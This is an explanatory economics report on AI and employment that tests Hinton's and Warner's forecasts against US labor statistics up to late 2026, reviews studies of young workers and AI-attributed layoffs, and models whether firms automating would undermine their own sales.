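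Restrepo suspects that the preference for human workers is weaker than it seems. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly and never gets tired, and asks who would insist on a human. He also asks whether parents would keep a sick child from better treatment because it lacked "the human touch". His argument is persuasive for medicine, where patients mostly want to get well, but less so for worship or sport, where the person is a large part of what people come for.

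Nobody seems to have counted how many people such work could employ, but current American employment gives a rough idea.

| Kind of work | People employed now, very roughly |
|---|---|
| Nursing, home care and child care | 10 million |
| Teaching | 6 million |
| Waiting tables, bartending, hairdressing and fitness training | 4 million |
| Sport, performance, worship and judging | 1 million |
| Total | 21 million |

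That is about an eighth of the labor force, so this work would have to grow eightfold to employ everyone. If customers insisted on a person for only a third of care, teaching and personal services, about 8 million of these jobs would remain.

Care and teaching have the most room to grow, since many old people would like more company and many parents would like smaller classes. Sport and performance have much less, because one match can entertain a billion viewers. Korinek and Suh find a similar pattern when they allow workers to differ in skill. Automation can then leave a shrinking group of superstars with ever higher pay while most workers lose.

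There could still be enough money to pay people for their work. If American output grew tenfold from today's $32.5 trillion, and buyers spent 5% of it on work they wanted a person to do, they would spend about $16 trillion, roughly as much as all American workers earn now. Smith similarly expects people in a very rich society to readily pay $300 for a haircut. They would do so only if they wanted a person to cut their hair, because a robot haircut would cost much less. Most of the money would also belong to whoever owned the machines, so other people's jobs would depend on what those owners liked to buy.

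## What employment figures show up to late 2026

Employment figures would show mass unemployment if it had begun, and they can test two shorter-term forecasts, one by Hinton and one by Senator Mark Warner. They cannot yet test the whole of Hinton's argument, because no AI can do every job.

Mass unemployment has not appeared in the United States. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, lower than when Hinton spoke at Georgetown. The clearest sign of trouble is among people in their early twenties in occupations where AI can do many of the tasks, and researchers disagree about how much of it AI has caused.

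### Two forecasts with dates

On 28 December 2025 CNN asked Hinton what he expected of AI in 2026. "We're going to see it having the capabilities to replace many, many jobs," he answered, according to Ma. He said AI could already replace jobs in call centers and that the length of the tasks it can complete doubles about every seven months. He also said that in a few years AI would do software projects that take a person a month, and that very few people would then be needed for them.

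If AI could manage one-hour tasks at the time, it would need about 7.4 doublings to reach tasks that take a month, or 170 hours of work. At seven months each, those doublings would take a little over four years, until the spring of 2030.

Hinton forecast what AI would be able to do in 2026. Low unemployment doesn't refute that forecast, because employers can leave a capable system unused. AI improved a great deal during the year, but none of the models Epoch AI tested in November met its standard for an employee, so the forecast holds better for tasks than for whole jobs. Ma's article opened with a stronger version that employment figures can test, in which AI would improve enough "to wipe out more human workers".

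Warner's forecast that unemployment among recent college graduates could reach 25% is easier to check. The forecast period ends by December 2028, counting from the date of Fortune's first story. Their unemployment rate is now 5.2%, so it would have to rise almost fivefold in two years.

If roughly 7 million recent graduates are in the labor force, a rise in their unemployment rate from 5.2% to 25% would add 1.4 million unemployed people but raise the national rate by only 0.8 percentage points.

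### The national figures for November 2026

The Bureau of Labor Statistics published its November figures on 4 December. The table's November figures come from Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), which copies the bureau's data.

| Measure | November 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| Participation rate (share of adults in the labor force) | 62.5% | 61.8% |
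| Change in jobs during the month | +41,000 | −6,000 |
| Rise in hourly pay over 12 months | 3.9% | 3.0% |

In December 2025, when Hinton made his forecast on CNN, the US unemployment rate was 4.4%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026).

Unemployment may have fallen in November because people gave up looking for work. The labor force shrank by 178,000 during the month and by 1 million over the year, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026). But the monthly change is too small to mean much. The household survey cannot reliably detect a monthly change in employment smaller than about 650,000, according to the bureau's October 2026 edition of *The Employment Situation*.

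The yearly change is probably an error. Each January the bureau adopts new population estimates without revising the earlier months, which leaves a break in the series. Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, cites an experimental series from the bureau that removes the break and shows the labor force growing by 337,000 over the year. The same break distorts the fall in participation shown in the table.

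Other measures don't suggest much hidden unemployment either. Among people aged 25 to 54, 80.7% had a job in November, just over a percentage point below the record set in 2000. In October, 6.0 million people outside the labor force wanted a job, but only 448,000 of them had stopped looking because they thought no job was available to them. The broader unemployment rate, which includes some of these people, was 7.9% when calculated from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' October counts, less than half its level in late 2009.

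Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000. The bureau also cut its estimates for September and October by 78,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Because net immigration is now close to zero, the country needs far fewer new jobs to keep unemployment steady than it did a few years ago, when these numbers would have looked like the start of a recession. The economist Dean Baker says in Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) that the recent average of 47,000 a month is enough by most estimates.

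If AI were already replacing office workers in large numbers, graduates would probably be affected first. Robert Half (2025), a staffing company, put unemployment among people over 25 with a bachelor's degree or more at 2.9% in November 2025. In October 2026 it was 2.6%. Professional and business services, which include law, accounting and consulting, have added 269,000 jobs since October 2025. The information industry lost 33,000 jobs between August and October 2026, but it includes film and telecommunications as well as software publishing.

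Long-term unemployment looks more like what Hinton fears. In November, 28% of the unemployed had been looking for work for at least 27 weeks, the highest share since December 2021. Berger explains that the share rose because the number of people out of work for less than 15 weeks fell over the past year, while the number out of work for longer barely changed. Still, the improving job market has done little for the long-term unemployed.

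### Recent graduates

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York tracks graduates aged 22 to 27. Their unemployment rate was 5.6% in early 2026, according to Sina (新浪网), and has since fallen to 5.2%. But 42.5% of those with jobs do work that doesn't usually require a degree, according to *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026), a report on the local news site FingerLakes1. That share was above 40% for much of the past three decades, so chatbots can't be the main cause.

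Recent graduates used to have lower unemployment than the average worker. *New U.S. college grads now have higher unemployment than the average worker* (Olson, 2026) shows that this changed in early 2019, almost four years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By June 2026 the gap was the widest on record. Something other than AI started the gap, though AI may have widened it since.

Many recent graduates say AI is making it harder to find work, but economists are less sure (Gaines, 2026). Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock, had worried that 2026 graduates could face the highest unemployment in years even without a recession, and that summer was a good test of his concern.

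*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no statistically significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, either compared with the four previous summers or relative to older graduates and young people without a degree. The paper used the government's household survey to follow people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. It compared summers with summers because unemployment in this group is always nearly two points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, as a whole class starts looking for work at once.

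They also counted graduates who said they wanted a job but were not searching, a group they call the "sidelined unemployed". Including this group adds nearly two points to the rate, but that broader rate did not rise significantly either.

The household survey includes few recent graduates, which limits what Fairlie and Wu could detect. In a sample of 1,000 people with 7% unemployment, the margin of error is about 1.6 points, so a rise to 8% could easily go unnoticed, though a rise toward Warner's 25% could not.

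### The Stanford payroll study

The strongest evidence that AI is already reducing young people's employment comes from the payroll company ADP, which pays about one in six American workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used its records for millions of workers up to June 2026. They found no widespread job displacement, but employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

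The researchers sort occupations by the exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026). They count who is still on the payroll, whereas Sanders's staff treat exposure as job loss.

The 19% is how far young people's employment in exposed occupations has fallen behind their employment in other occupations since ChatGPT came out, not the share of young people whom AI has put out of work. Suppose each group started with 100 young workers. If the group in other occupations has since grown to 110, a 19% gap means that the exposed group has shrunk to 89. Of the 21 jobs between them, 11 were lost and 10 are growth that the exposed group missed. According to 虎嗅网, most of the shortfall comes from employers hiring less, and little of it from layoffs.

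The gap is also compatible with low national unemployment. About 13 million Americans aged 22 to 25 have jobs. If a third of them work in exposed occupations, a 19% gap amounts to a million missing jobs, or 0.6% of the labor force. Many of the people who would have held those jobs are working elsewhere or studying.

In an earlier version, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) checked whether the decline arose because the companies hiring young programmers had a bad few years. They compared workers in more and less exposed occupations within the same company, so that a general hiring freeze would affect both groups and cancel out. Employment of young workers in the more exposed occupations still fell by 16% relative to those in less exposed ones. The result also held when technology companies were excluded. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI automates the work, and were small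 where it mainly assists people.

The newest version is more cautious. According to 虎嗅网, the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, but it shrinks when the researchers account for education. Part of it began before AI was widely used, and it is larger in ADP's records than in some national surveys. After the researchers improved their data, the within-company result depended more on the choice of statistical model. They describe the gap as a pattern and don't claim to have proved its cause.

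Erik Brynjolfsson, the study's lead author, is confident that the pattern is real. "Whatever it is, it's not going away," he told Fortune (2026). His careful wording allows for causes other than AI.

### Studies that found little or no effect

The most precise negative result comes from Denmark, where researchers can link surveys to official records of everyone's pay and hours. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, including programmers, accountants and customer support staff. They compared those whose employers encouraged chatbot use with those whose employers did not. By the end of 2024, chatbots had made no significant difference to earnings or hours in any occupation, and they could rule out average effects larger than 1%. Users saved about 3% of their time.

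That is strong evidence about chatbots in Denmark in 2023 and 2024, but it is two years old, and agents that work alone for hours were rare then. Comparing workplaces also misses any effect that is equal across all of them, such as a general reluctance to create new jobs.

The Budget Lab at Yale University asked in October 2025 whether Americans were changing occupations unusually fast. It used a dissimilarity index:

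index = ½ × the sum of |share of workers now − share then| over all occupations

The index of occupational change is the share of workers who would have to switch occupations to restore the old mix. If clerks fall from 10% of workers to 8% and nurses rise from 5% to 7%, with nothing else changed, the index is 2%. Since ChatGPT's release, the American index had risen only about one percentage point more than it did over a similar period in the early years of the internet, and part of the rise had started before the release. The index would show large movements between occupations, but it wouldn't show that a law firm had stopped hiring juniors if the proportion of lawyers there stayed the same.

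The Federal Reserve's regional banks have published evidence on both sides. In August 2025, economists at the St. Louis bank found a correlation of 0.47 between an occupation's exposure to AI and the rise in its unemployment since 2022, which means exposure was associated with about a fifth of the variation between occupations. They compared only a small number of broad occupational groups, so the result could depend heavily on computing, which had a slump of its own. In a survey the New York bank published in September 2025, only 1% of service firms in the region said they had laid anyone off because of AI in the previous six months, though 13% expected to in the next six.

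Anthropic's economists reported in March 2026 that they had found no systematic rise in unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI. They measured exposure partly by what people use Claude for, which is more realistic than measuring only what AI could do in theory. They also saw tentative signs that employers were hiring fewer people aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations. Anthropic has an interest in finding little harm, but its tentative finding about young workers agrees with Stanford's.

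### Interest rates, overhiring and why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they count different things. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a bar is missing from Stanford's count of jobs exposed to AI, but counts as employed in Fairlie and Wu's study. Both results can therefore be right, and young people may be getting shut out of some careers but still finding other work.

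The studies also cover different ages and occupations. Fairlie and Wu look mainly at all recent graduates, including nurses and teachers, so a sharp fall in hiring for a few office occupations would look smaller in their results.

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates from near zero in March 2022, before ChatGPT appeared that November, and took them above 5% in 2023. Technology companies, which had hired heavily while rates were low, started to cut back. Because programming is among the occupations most exposed to AI, a slump in software caused entirely by interest rates would look like an effect of AI in any study that compares exposed occupations before and after 2022.

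Comparing workers within one company only partly solves this. A company short of money often stops hiring beginners before it makes other cuts, because beginners need training and it doesn't have to dismiss anyone. Employment among its young programmers would then fall relative to its older ones even if AI had no effect.

The timing of the early job losses raises doubts about AI's role in them. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab cites a 2026 study by Tucker that found less hiring of young people in industries exposed to AI immediately after ChatGPT's release. Few employers could have reorganized work around a new chatbot within weeks, and some of the study's trends may have begun earlier. Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University, made the same point about young workers at a Senate hearing in July, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data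 on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026).

But the timing also suggests that interest rates aren't the whole explanation. By the end of 2025 the Federal Reserve had brought its rate below 4%, and companies that overhired in 2021 had had years to adjust. If rates and overhiring were the only causes, the Stanford gap should have begun to close. Instead, it widened by four points in the year to June 2026, while AI got much better. Rates are still high enough to matter, and CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links that month's weak hiring to them and to inflation. Most plausibly, interest rates and overhiring caused much of the early gap, and AI accounts for a growing part of it.

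Remote work is another possible explanation. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was higher among graduates in occupations that people can do from home. Employers can move such jobs abroad, and beginners may learn less when their colleagues are not in the office. But the 2025 Stanford result held when the researchers excluded those occupations.

### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

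Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, tracks the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers announced 75,321 cuts in November 2026, 71% more than in October. But they announced 692,510 in the first 11 months of the year, 41% fewer than in the same period of 2025, according to Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*.

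Cuts attributed to AI, by contrast, rose. They came to 20,992 in November, or 28% of the total, and to 142,393 for the year so far, or 21%, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). The year-to-date figure is 160% higher than a year earlier. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, says in Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) that consumer goods makers and insurers now give AI as a reason, "not just technology companies".

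By this count, AI accounts for less than 1% of the roughly 20 million layoffs and dismissals in a normal year. If all 142,393 people were still looking for work, they would add less than 0.1 percentage points to the unemployment rate.

The count also varies widely from month to month. October's figure was about 1,300, a sixteenth of November's. The jump reflects the timing of a few large announcements, since AI's ability to replace people did not grow that much in a month. Some of the announced cuts are planned for years ahead. Procter & Gamble, for example, said in November that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30% by 2030.

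Employers have good reasons to exaggerate AI's role. Investors would rather hear that a company has become more efficient than that it hired too many people or that its sales are falling. Juliet Schor, an economist and sociologist at Boston College, told senators in October 2025 that AI may serve as a "fairly socially acceptable reason for laying off workers", according to MeriTalk (2025). The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Fairlie and Wu quote, says that until December 2025 AI was not good enough to do the jobs that companies were cutting. Andreessen invests in AI companies and would rather not see them blamed. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports advice from Challenger's firm and the data company Lightcast that a layoff plan should name the work that AI changes. Such a plan would be far easier to check than a press release about efficiency.

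Other employers have reasons to keep quiet, since admitting that software replaced people can anger customers and unions and frightens the remaining staff. They can call the cuts a restructuring, or they can wait for people to leave and not replace them, which leaves no layoff to explain. The Stanford study suggests that most of the effect on young people takes this second form, which Challenger's count would miss.

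In a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in the summer of 2026, about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). Three percent of employed Americans would be nearly 5 million people, more than 20 times the 214,218 AI-related cuts that Challenger has counted since 2023. About 40 respondents made up the 3%, and they may not know why they lost their jobs, but even 2% would be over 3 million people. About 6% of respondents said they had found a kind of job that did not exist before AI, and 9% said AI had helped them get promoted.

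The true number of jobs lost to AI probably lies between the two counts. Even 5 million over more than three years would be less than a tenth of ordinary layoffs and dismissals in that time. Since unemployment is low, most of those people have either found other work or stopped looking.

### Call centers, pay and productivity

Call centers are the best place to test Hinton's claims about particular jobs, because he has said that AI can already replace the people who work there. The data company Revelio Labs reported in October 2026 that call center employment worldwide was 5.3% below its peak of December 2023. Hinton is right about the direction, but employment has been shrinking by only about 2% a year. At that rate, it would take some 80 years to fall by four-fifths, the drop that would result if call centers matched his niece's gain in speed. The decline could accelerate as companies learn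 to trust the software. AI may not be responsible for all of the decline, since websites and apps were taking over simple requests before chatbots could.

Hinton's prediction of much higher profits fits the data better than his prediction of massive unemployment. In the third quarter of 2026, employee pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income (the total income from everything the country produces), down from about 58% in 1970. Most of the decline happened long before generative AI, and economists also blame weaker unions, foreign competition and the growth of very profitable companies.

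Data centers can lower the pay share of gross income without replacing any workers, because gross income includes depreciation, the yearly cost of equipment wearing out. If the roughly $700 billion that the four big technology companies are spending in 2026 buys equipment that lasts five years, depreciation would be $140 billion a year. Adding that to a national income of $32.5 trillion would reduce the pay share by about 0.2 percentage points even if every worker kept the same job and wage. The real effect is smaller because some of the equipment is abroad.

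Hourly pay has also lagged behind prices, rising 3.0% in the year to November while prices rose 3.7%, according to Rainey. An hour's pay therefore bought about 0.7% less than a year before. Employers desperate for workers would have offered more. But inflation alone can also reduce what pay buys, as it did in 2022, when hardly anyone used AI at work.

Output per hour is harder to reconcile with mass replacement. It grew by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter, close to its average since the Second World War. If AI took over 5% of all working hours and output stayed the same, output per hour would rise by 5.3%. Even if AI were responsible for all of the past year's growth, it could have replaced only about 2% of hours, which is still the work of more than 2 million people. But productivity was growing before AI, so the true figure must be much lower. The calculation also can't separate AI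 that replaces a worker from AI that helps one produce more.

### What the figures would look like if Hinton were right

A recession also raises unemployment, so a high rate alone would not prove Hinton right. In a recession, companies need fewer people because they sell less. If AI replaced workers, companies would need fewer people even while selling as much as before or more.

| Measure | In a recession | If AI replaces workers on a large scale | Late 2026 |
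|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | Rises, then falls | Rises and stays high | 4.0%, falling |
| Experienced workers in exposed jobs | Suffer along with others | Fall behind others | No gap like that of young workers |
| Output per hour | Usually grows slowly at first | Grows much faster than before | Up 2.1%, about average |
| People out of work for 15 weeks or more | Increase, then decrease | Keep increasing | Little change in a year |
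| Workers' share of income | Often rises at first | Falls quickly | 49.6%, after a long decline |

Layoffs of experienced workers are the first thing to watch for. Slow hiring of beginners is consistent with Hinton's view, but high interest rates or cautious employers could also explain it. Layoffs of experienced accountants and programmers at companies with growing sales would be much harder to explain without AI.

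Hinton's main claim is that displaced people will find no other jobs, and a simple model shows why that matters more than the number of layoffs. Let s be the share of employed people who become unemployed each month, and f the share of unemployed people who find work. If both stay constant and nobody enters or leaves the labor force, unemployment settles at

unemployment rate = s ÷ (s + f)

The table starts with made-up values close to the real American ones.

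| What changes | s | f | Unemployment settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.2% | 29% | 4.0% |
| Twice as many people lose their jobs | 2.4% | 29% | 7.6% |
| Finding work becomes half as likely | 1.2% | 14.5% | 7.6% |
| Finding work becomes a quarter as likely | 1.2% | 7.25% | 14.2% |

In the last row, employers lay off no more people than usual, but unemployment rises above its peaks in the early 1980s and after 2008. No one could see that rise coming from counts of AI layoffs.

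If the chance of finding work suddenly fell to a quarter of its previous level, unemployment would also rise fast, passing 10% in about ten months. About 1.5 million more people would be out of work after the first month, far more than the smallest change the household survey can detect. A slower decline would be harder to detect. If unemployment took five years to reach 10%, the number of unemployed would grow by about 170,000 a month, and it would take at least four months of survey data to distinguish that growth from chance. Low unemployment in December 2026 is therefore good evidence that mass unemployment has not started, but it is little guide to 2028.

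## Whether firms that replace workers would lose their customers

Companies that replaced workers on a large scale might damage their own sales. At Georgetown, Sanders asked Hinton whether Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos, Mark Zuckerberg and Larry Ellison were worried about massive unemployment. "They should be but I don't think they are," Hinton answered, according to Combs. He said many of them had not grasped that if workers lose their pay, "there will be nobody to buy their products".

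The argument behind the remark is that when firms cut staff to save money, total pay falls, and sales fall too because workers are also customers. This may not stop a company from cutting staff, because its own workers are only a tiny part of its market. In a popular story, Henry Ford doubled his workers' pay in 1914 so that they could afford his cars. Ford had roughly 13,000 workers and made more than 200,000 cars that year, so even if every worker had bought a new car annually, they would have bought only about 6% of the output.

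### One firm's choice and the result for a hundred

Suppose 100 equal firms sell to one another's workers and divide all sales equally. Each can replace a department whose workers earn $1 million a year with AI that costs $600,000, saving $400,000. Each time a firm does this, the displaced workers find no other jobs and spend $800,000 a year less at the 100 firms, so each firm loses $8,000 of sales. For simplicity, every dollar of lost sales is a dollar of lost profit.

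| Change in one firm's yearly profit | The other 99 keep their workers | The other 99 replace theirs |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps its workers | $0 | −$792,000 |
| It replaces them | +$392,000 | −$400,000 |

A firm earns $392,000 more by replacing its department, whatever the other firms do, so an executive who fully understood Hinton's point would still replace the workers. If all 100 firms do so, each saves $400,000 but loses $800,000 of sales, which leaves it worse off than if none had. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

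An agreement among the firms to keep their workers would be hard to maintain. If 50 of them made the decision together, each department they replaced would cost the group $400,000 in sales, the same amount it saved. A larger group would earn more if all its members kept their workers, but any member could earn $392,000 more by leaving the agreement.

### The layoff trap

Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas worked out the general case in *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), first posted in March. They assume a single industry of identical firms, which choose once how much work to automate. AI costs less than workers, displaced workers recover only part of their lost pay, and each firm gets an equal share of what customers spend. Automation also gets harder the further a firm takes it. The results are then

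share of tasks each firm automates = (s − ℓ ÷ N) ÷ k

share that would maximize all firms' profits = (s − ℓ) ÷ k

Here s is the saving on each automated task, ℓ is the total sales firms lose for each automated task, N is the number of firms, and k measures how quickly automation gets harder. Suppose for each dollar of pay it replaces, AI saves 70 cents and the lost wages reduce total sales by 50 cents. With 100 firms and k equal to 1, each firm automates 69.5% of its tasks, although they would all earn the most if each automated 20%.

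With only one firm, the two formulas give the same answer, because a monopolist bears the whole loss of sales. The model therefore predicts the most excess automation in industries with many competitors, such as customer support. AI that produces more than a worker makes the excess larger. Each firm hopes to use the extra output to take customers from its rivals, but when all of them try, none of them gains customers.

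Ganz (2026), in *Marx, Keynes, and A.I*, identifies this as Karl Marx's idea of coercive competition. Each firm has to cut costs to survive, but when they all do, they undermine the market they depend on.

Falk and Tsoukalas compare six remedies by whether they change a firm's reason to automate one more task.

| Remedy | What happens in the model | Removes the excess? |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Displaced workers recover more of their pay and spend more | Partly |
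| Universal basic income | Sales rise by the same amount whether or not a firm automates | No |
| Tax on profits | The state takes the same fraction of profit either way | No |
| Shares for workers | Some of the profit returns as spending | Partly |
| Private bargaining | Firms gain by breaking any agreement | No |
| Tax on each automated task | Each firm pays for the sales its rivals lose | Yes |

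In the 100-firm example, the last remedy would be a tax of $792,000 on each replaced department. Replacement would then cost a firm $400,000 instead of earning it $392,000, so all the firms would keep their workers.

Retraining would eliminate the excess automation if displaced workers regained all their former pay. If they earned more than before, firms would automate too little, because most of the workers' extra spending would go to each firm's rivals. But Falk and Tsoukalas note that displaced workers have usually suffered large and lasting losses of income.

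The ranking concerns only the lost sales, and Falk and Tsoukalas warn that it is not a verdict on every kind of basic income. They have also softened their claims. In the first version, they said that "only" a tax on automation could correct the problem. The abstract that Ganz quoted in August no longer contained that word, and in a November revision they argue only that the effect can survive while an economy is slow to adjust.

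### Where the money goes

Economists had already criticized a popular version of the argument in February 2026, a Citrini Research scenario in which AI layoffs push American unemployment above 10% by 2028. *Citrini's scenario is a great but deeply flawed thought* summarizes it as one in which AI destroys office jobs "without replacing them or buying anything outside the sector".

The economist Brian Albrecht replied in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* (Economic Forces, 2026) that every dollar of output is income to someone. If workers' share of income fell from 56% to 46%, the other ten points would go to owners. Owners would spend some of that income and save the rest, and their savings would pay for investment such as data centers.

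This is also a serious objection to the layoff trap. In the 100-firm example, AI suppliers receive $60 million a year, and none of it comes back as sales. Falk and Tsoukalas's equations also leave out any spending of the money that firms pay for AI. If the suppliers, their staff and their shareholders spent 80% of it at the 100 firms, total sales would fall by $32 million instead of $80 million. Each firm would then lose $320,000 of sales but save $400,000, a net gain of $80,000. The firms escape the trap if more than two-thirds of the money returns as sales, but the displaced workers still have no pay.

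Falk and Tsoukalas find that if owners spend their profits, this reduces the excess but cannot remove it when the lost sales exceed the saving. That result leaves out the AI suppliers' income. They describe their single-industry model as conservative, because layoffs in one industry also reduce sales in others. But money that leaves one industry can become another's sales, so modeling only one industry could also exaggerate the problem.

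Albrecht is right that every dollar of output is someone's income, but this doesn't rule out a slump. It was also true in 1933, when output had fallen sharply. Owners' savings keep sales up only if somebody borrows or invests the money, and companies seldom build new capacity when they expect fewer customers.

For now, investment in AI is adding to demand. In *Monetary Policy During Technological Transformation*, Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan (2026) estimate a model in which companies spend heavily on a new technology before it makes them more productive, which raises demand and inflation at first. Using loan data from large American banks, they also find that since early 2023, credit commitments for investment have grown about 6% more for companies in industries that supply the AI build-out than for other borrowers at the same bank, even though the suppliers' interest rates rose by 0.4 percentage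 points more. This demand would shrink if the build-out stopped.

Spending by rich households can also replace some of what the lost customers spent. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, argues that high share prices have so far done more than AI investment to support spending, because people who feel richer spend more. A market crash could end that support.

Even if total spending did not fall, it would go to different companies, because billionaires would not buy the groceries and household goods that workers had bought. Ellison's Oracle sells mainly to companies and governments, so it might lose few customers directly. Bezos's Amazon sells household goods to millions of workers, and Zuckerberg's Meta sells advertising, which is worth little if the people who see it have no money. Hinton's warning therefore applies much more to Bezos and Zuckerberg than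 to Ellison.

Governments could also buy more, or give people money to spend. But the United States raises most of its federal revenue from taxes on pay and personal income, and much of that revenue would disappear along with the jobs. The government would have to borrow or find something else to tax just when it needed to spend more.

### Lower prices and lower wages

Citrini's scenario describes a spiral of layoffs and falling sales with "no natural brake". Albrecht answers that falling prices are the brake. If AI makes goods 10% cheaper, a nurse who spent $40,000 a year on them can buy the same goods for $36,000 and spend the other $4,000 on something else. Falk and Tsoukalas accept that their model, which counts sales in dollars, understates this benefit.

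Cheaper goods help most when companies face real competition. If a company keeps the saving as profit, the nurse has nothing extra to spend. Falling prices can also hurt people in debt. A worker whose pay drops by a fifth still owes the same mortgage payment, even if groceries are cheaper.

Lower wages could also keep firms from replacing workers. If the department in the 100-firm example accepted $600,000 instead of $1 million, the firm would have no reason to replace it. The workers would keep their jobs but lose 40% of their pay. If they cut their spending in proportion, the firms would still lose $320,000 of sales for each department. Falk and Tsoukalas make the same point about their own model, in which falling wages can stop automation only by impoverishing the workers.

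### What central banks can do

When people spend too little, a central bank can cut interest rates, which makes it cheaper to borrow and less rewarding to save. Fornaro and Wolf (2026) study this in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, using a model of a whole economy in which workers spend everything they earn and owners save part of their income. As AI takes over more tasks in the model, the owners' share of income rises.

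In their numerical example, that share rises from 40% to 43%, and the economy can then produce 10% more. The table shows the long-run results their equations imply, with initial output set to 100.

| | Before AI | Interest rate stays the same | Central bank maintains full employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 93 | 110 |
| Workers' income | 60 | 53 | 63 |
| Owners' income | 40 | 40 | 47 |

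The technology is the same in the last two columns. If the central bank holds the interest rate after inflation constant, there are too few customers and output falls, even though the economy could produce more. If it keeps everyone employed, workers end up slightly better off than before, though their spending drops at first. Fornaro and Wolf chose the numbers as an illustration and say they are not predicting a slump.

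The central bank could fail for two reasons. The first is inflation. As machines take over tasks, employers will hire everyone only if pay falls relative to prices. They rarely cut pay in dollars, so prices have to rise instead. American inflation is already well above the Federal Reserve's 2% target, so the bank has limited room to allow more.

The second problem comes after the investment boom, when workers' weak spending could mean that full employment requires an interest rate below zero. Central banks can't push rates far below zero, because people would hold cash instead.

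Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, warned in February 2026 that the Fed might be unable to relieve unemployment caused by AI "without also increasing inflationary pressure", according to Bloomberg's *Cook Says Fed May Not Be Able to Counter AI-Driven Job Loss* (2026). Lower interest rates help workers who lost their jobs because customers stopped buying, but they do much less for workers who were replaced by a cheaper machine while their employer's sales were strong.

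### A slump, or richer owners

Lost sales probably wouldn't stop companies from replacing workers. A firm with falling sales has even more reason to cut costs, and keeping its workers would not bring its customers back.

A slump is possible, but only if layoffs come faster than people can find new jobs, owners save much of their gains, new investment is too low to absorb those savings, and governments and central banks respond too weakly. Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for falling profits at the same time as mass layoffs, since a technology that cuts costs would normally raise profits. They say displacement has not reached the necessary scale and speed, and they have identified a weakness in the economy rather than a crisis already under way.

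The argument is much stronger as a prediction that income will become more concentrated. Workers' share of income falls in both of Fornaro and Wolf's outcomes, and owners are no poorer even in the slump. The owners' loss in the 100-firm example also depends on AI being fairly expensive. If the AI cost $100,000 per department instead of $600,000, each firm would save $900,000 and lose $800,000 of sales, so all 100 would gain, while the displaced workers would be no better off.

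A forum post, *Beware profit driven automation that shrinks the economy*, takes this to its extreme. If workers receive 60% of income and automation shifts all income to the owners, the owners gain as long as output falls by less than 60%. The post's example is a taxi firm whose drivers are also its passengers, and a commenter reasonably objected that no real firm is like that. But the arithmetic shows why Hinton's warning may not sway the men Sanders named, since they could lose many of their customers and still end up richer.

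## What each side would do for workers

AI's owners could stay rich while displaced workers lose their pay, so most proposals to help workers rely on the government. Sanders wants workers and the public to own part of the companies, and would halt new data centers until Congress acts. Hinton supports a basic income but doubts that money can make up for a lost job. The AI companies have also published plans, which are least specific about the worst case.

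Any federal bill not passed before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, but President Trump can veto bills until January 2029.

### Shorter weeks, a tax on automation and shares for workers

The October 2025 report by Sanders's staff, best known for its figure of 97 million jobs, also recommends remedies, including a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, a "robot tax" on large companies and a share in ownership for workers.

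Sanders had already introduced a bill for the shorter week in March 2024. It would have lowered the overtime threshold from 40 hours a week to 32 over four years, but it expired with that Congress. Paying the same weekly wage for 32 hours raises hourly pay by 25%. Output per hour grew 2.1% last year, and four years at that rate would add only 9%, so the labor cost of each product would rise by about 15%, giving employers another reason to buy machines. Sanders answers that employers can afford it because productivity has grown far more than pay since 1973. Many can, but some small restaurants may not be able to.

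In an April 2026 policy paper, OpenAI suggested voluntary trials of a four-day week that would "hold output and service levels constant" (quoted in Business Today, 2026). That could work in an office where AI saves everyone a fifth of their time, but it would not work in a hospital, because patients need care on Fridays that nurses can't give in advance.

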